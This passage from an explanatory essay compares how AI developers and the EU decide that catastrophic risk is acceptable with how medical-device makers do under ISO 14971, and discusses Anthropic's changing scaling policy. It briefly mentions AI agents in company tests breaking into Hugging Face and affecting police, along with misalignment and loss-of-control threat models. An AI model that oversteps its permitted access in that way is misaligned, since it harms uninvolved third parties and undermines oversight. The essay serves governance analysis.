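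The average also doesn't show how the injuries are spread over time. If they come from unrelated mistakes, there will be roughly 1,000 every day. But every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so the same average could come from a single flaw that appears on one day in a thousand and injures a million people. The developer would see nothing wrong on the other 999 days. The world's hospitals could probably treat 1,000 extra patients a day, but not a million at once.

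Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security program disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Developers can limit this kind of event by giving each new version to 1% of users first, which would cut the million injuries to 10,000 if they discover the flaw quickly. They could also set a limit on the injuries that any one cause could produce, in addition to their limit on the average.

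### Unlike benefits

When doctors weigh a pump's risks against its benefits, both fall on the same patients. But a general assistant may benefit some users and harm others, such as by saving a programmer an hour a day and encouraging a teenager's eating disorder. If the developer adds up the benefits and harms across all users, the time saved for millions of programmers could outweigh almost any harm to teenagers, and the developer could accept that harm without trying to reduce it.

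It would be better to weigh each use separately where the developer can control it separately. For example, a developer can limit conversations about dieting without making the assistant worse at programming. It also helps to apply the rule that a company must first reduce a risk as far as it reasonably can, because a large benefit elsewhere then can't excuse a missing safeguard. Neither remedy shows how to compare different kinds of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to weigh a large volume of small harms, such as distress caused by chatbots, against the risk that an AI-controlled chemical plant causes pollution and injury. They treat this as a value judgement that somebody has to elicit from the people affected.

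### People who never agreed

Disclosure works for a pump because a doctor reads it and can discuss the risk with the patient. But a disclosure can't protect people who never use the product. Neither Hugging Face, in OpenAI's test, nor the Philadelphia police, in Anthropic's, had agreed to take part, and a warning in either company's documentation would have made no difference to them.

Other industries have had to deal with bystanders. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a public inquiry into nuclear safety led Britain's Health and Safety Executive to publish its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The regulator suggests limiting the yearly risk of death to about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. AI has had no equivalent of the public process that produced these figures, and people who object have to do so outside any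 such process. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who work for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.

### Harm without an upper limit

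A single pump is unlikely to do anything worse than kill the patient connected to it. Anthropic's use of "catastrophic risk" includes existential threats, which could kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance each year of everyone dying means 8,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The first figure would be alarming and the second would be lower than the number of deaths caused by many household products, but nobody has data that could distinguish between the two probabilities.

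ISO's fallback of judging a risk on severity alone doesn't help here, because a company that applied it strictly could never release a model that might conceivably cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Nuclear engineers handle a similar problem by choosing the worst event their plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be difficult for AI because it is hard to list enough such events to cover the possibilities.

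They also suggest considering whether people could recover from a harm. A company could accept some risk of a week-long outage and a much smaller risk of anything permanent. This at least gives the company a reason to treat the two differently without putting an exact probability on either.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most formal rules for accepting risk. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Under its fourth commitment, according to *AI Act Documents*, companies set criteria for accepting systemic risks and use them to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model.

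The criteria include risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they can't adjust the level when a release is near. A company may release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

They also need a safety margin, which, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, has to allow for weaknesses in the company's tests and the chance that people will get around its safeguards. Suppose a company sets its limit at completing 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its model completes 38%, and the company adds ten points in case better prompting would have raised the score. The model passes with a total of 48%. If an outsider later finds a prompting method that adds 20 points, the margin was too small. The company had to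 guess its margin, whereas an engineer can calculate one for a pump's flow rate from the known error of the measuring instrument.

The company sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model. But under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

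### Who decides at the AI companies

The three leading American developers let their own executives or committees decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

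Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the company's leadership. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the decision belonged to internal governance bodies, which reviewed a written argument that the model was safe enough. None of the three companies defined acceptable risk as a number.

SaferAI, the French nonprofit that modelled cyberattacks, has proposed that developers first state how much risk they tolerate, for instance a 1% chance a year of an attack costing over $1 billion (an invented figure). They would then work out how good their safeguards had to be once a model reached a given score on hacking tests. Critics could dispute either the tolerance or the calculation. The calculation would still depend on an uncertain inference from test scores to real attacks.

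| | Who accepts the risk | Criterion | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer | Limits it set in advance, or a medical benefit that outweighs the risk | The device regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Its own risk tiers, plus a safety margin | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Benefits that justify the risk | The board and a trust must approve some decisions |
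| OpenAI, 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The board |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal governance bodies | A written case that the risk is acceptable | Nobody outside the company |
| SaferAI's proposal | The company's executives | A stated limit on probability and severity | The board, with advice from independent risk staff |

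The last column lists what each scheme provides for. A European regulator could still act against any of these companies under the AI Act.

### How Anthropic changed its criterion

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

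Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this promise. The current policy still describes the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risks low, but presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

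The policy allows Anthropic to consider marginal risk, meaning how much its models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to hold the company to its mission. Otherwise both receive it after the executives have approved it.

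The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for misuse by customers than for a company's loss of control over its own agents. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help from five chatbots, withdrawing one prevents very little. But suppose five companies each run agents that have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 4.9% a year, and it falls to about 3.9% if one company stops. That company was adding nearly its full 1%, even though its competitors ran similar agents.

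The criteria have also changed often. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Some revisions only clarified the wording, and the company publishes every revision. But the two executives who accept the risk also propose changes to the policy, and the board then approves those changes. ISO wants manufacturers to set their criteria in advance, partly so that results don't influence the criteria.

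A threshold fixed in advance can still be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

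### Doubts about the strongest models

In November 2026, some of the people closest to these decisions disagreed with their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't establish how many employees agreed with them, but the sources had more direct knowledge of the models than any regulator.

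One option the companies were debating was keeping future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in supports this. A pump maker can wait until just before release to make its final decision on whether to accept the remaining risk, because a prototype on a bench can't reach patients. The developer of a capable agent has to make that decision before using the agent inside the company, and perhaps before training it.

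Anthropic's policy partly covers internal use. When the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may already be in use by then. The August risk report also describes a review before internal deployment.

According to Johnson, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. Amodei wrote that the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that he might extend the delay in January. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

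### Sound procedure, weak evidence

A defender of these frameworks could point out that ISO 14971 also lets manufacturers set their own limits. Developers were always going to decide whether to release their models, so it is better that they name who decides, publish their reasons and invite criticism. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic only because there was a written assessment to examine. The delay in November also shows that a company following such a procedure will sometimes hold back a valuable product.

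The objection is that developers still call risks acceptable but lack the evidence that gives the term meaning. When a pump maker calls a risk acceptable, it has usually compared a measured rate with a limit. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August report rests on eight claims, including "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and "Threat modeling is sufficient". The second amounts to claiming that the list of dangers is complete enough. Anthropic deserves credit for stating this openly, but it has no past catastrophes to check the claim against.

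Bloomfield and Rushby would have developers make two judgements, one about how safe a system is and one about how confident they are in that assessment. The second can matter more. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and is 95% confident in its analysis. If the analysis is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

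This is about six times the developer's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Improving the model's safeguards against the listed dangers would hardly change the result.

Commercial pressure makes the judgement harder to trust. ISO does not count commercial advantage as a benefit, but when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it can count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which depends on its staying competitive. That benefit may be real, but the company would struggle to assess it impartially in the month when it raised more than $81 billion from investors.

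The defence is right that a developer following these steps can show that it made a considered decision. But the objection also seems right, because the developer can't yet show, as a pump maker can, that the remaining risk is low. This gives outsiders a strong claim to take part in the decision, particularly where they bear the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judging whether a risk is acceptable involves values that engineers have no special authority to settle, and they want regulators and affected people to have a say. In its own policy, Anthropic favours having third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei has suggested a law that would let a federal centre determine when a pause is warranted. Such a body would have the same incomplete list of hazards as the company, but it would not profit from the release.
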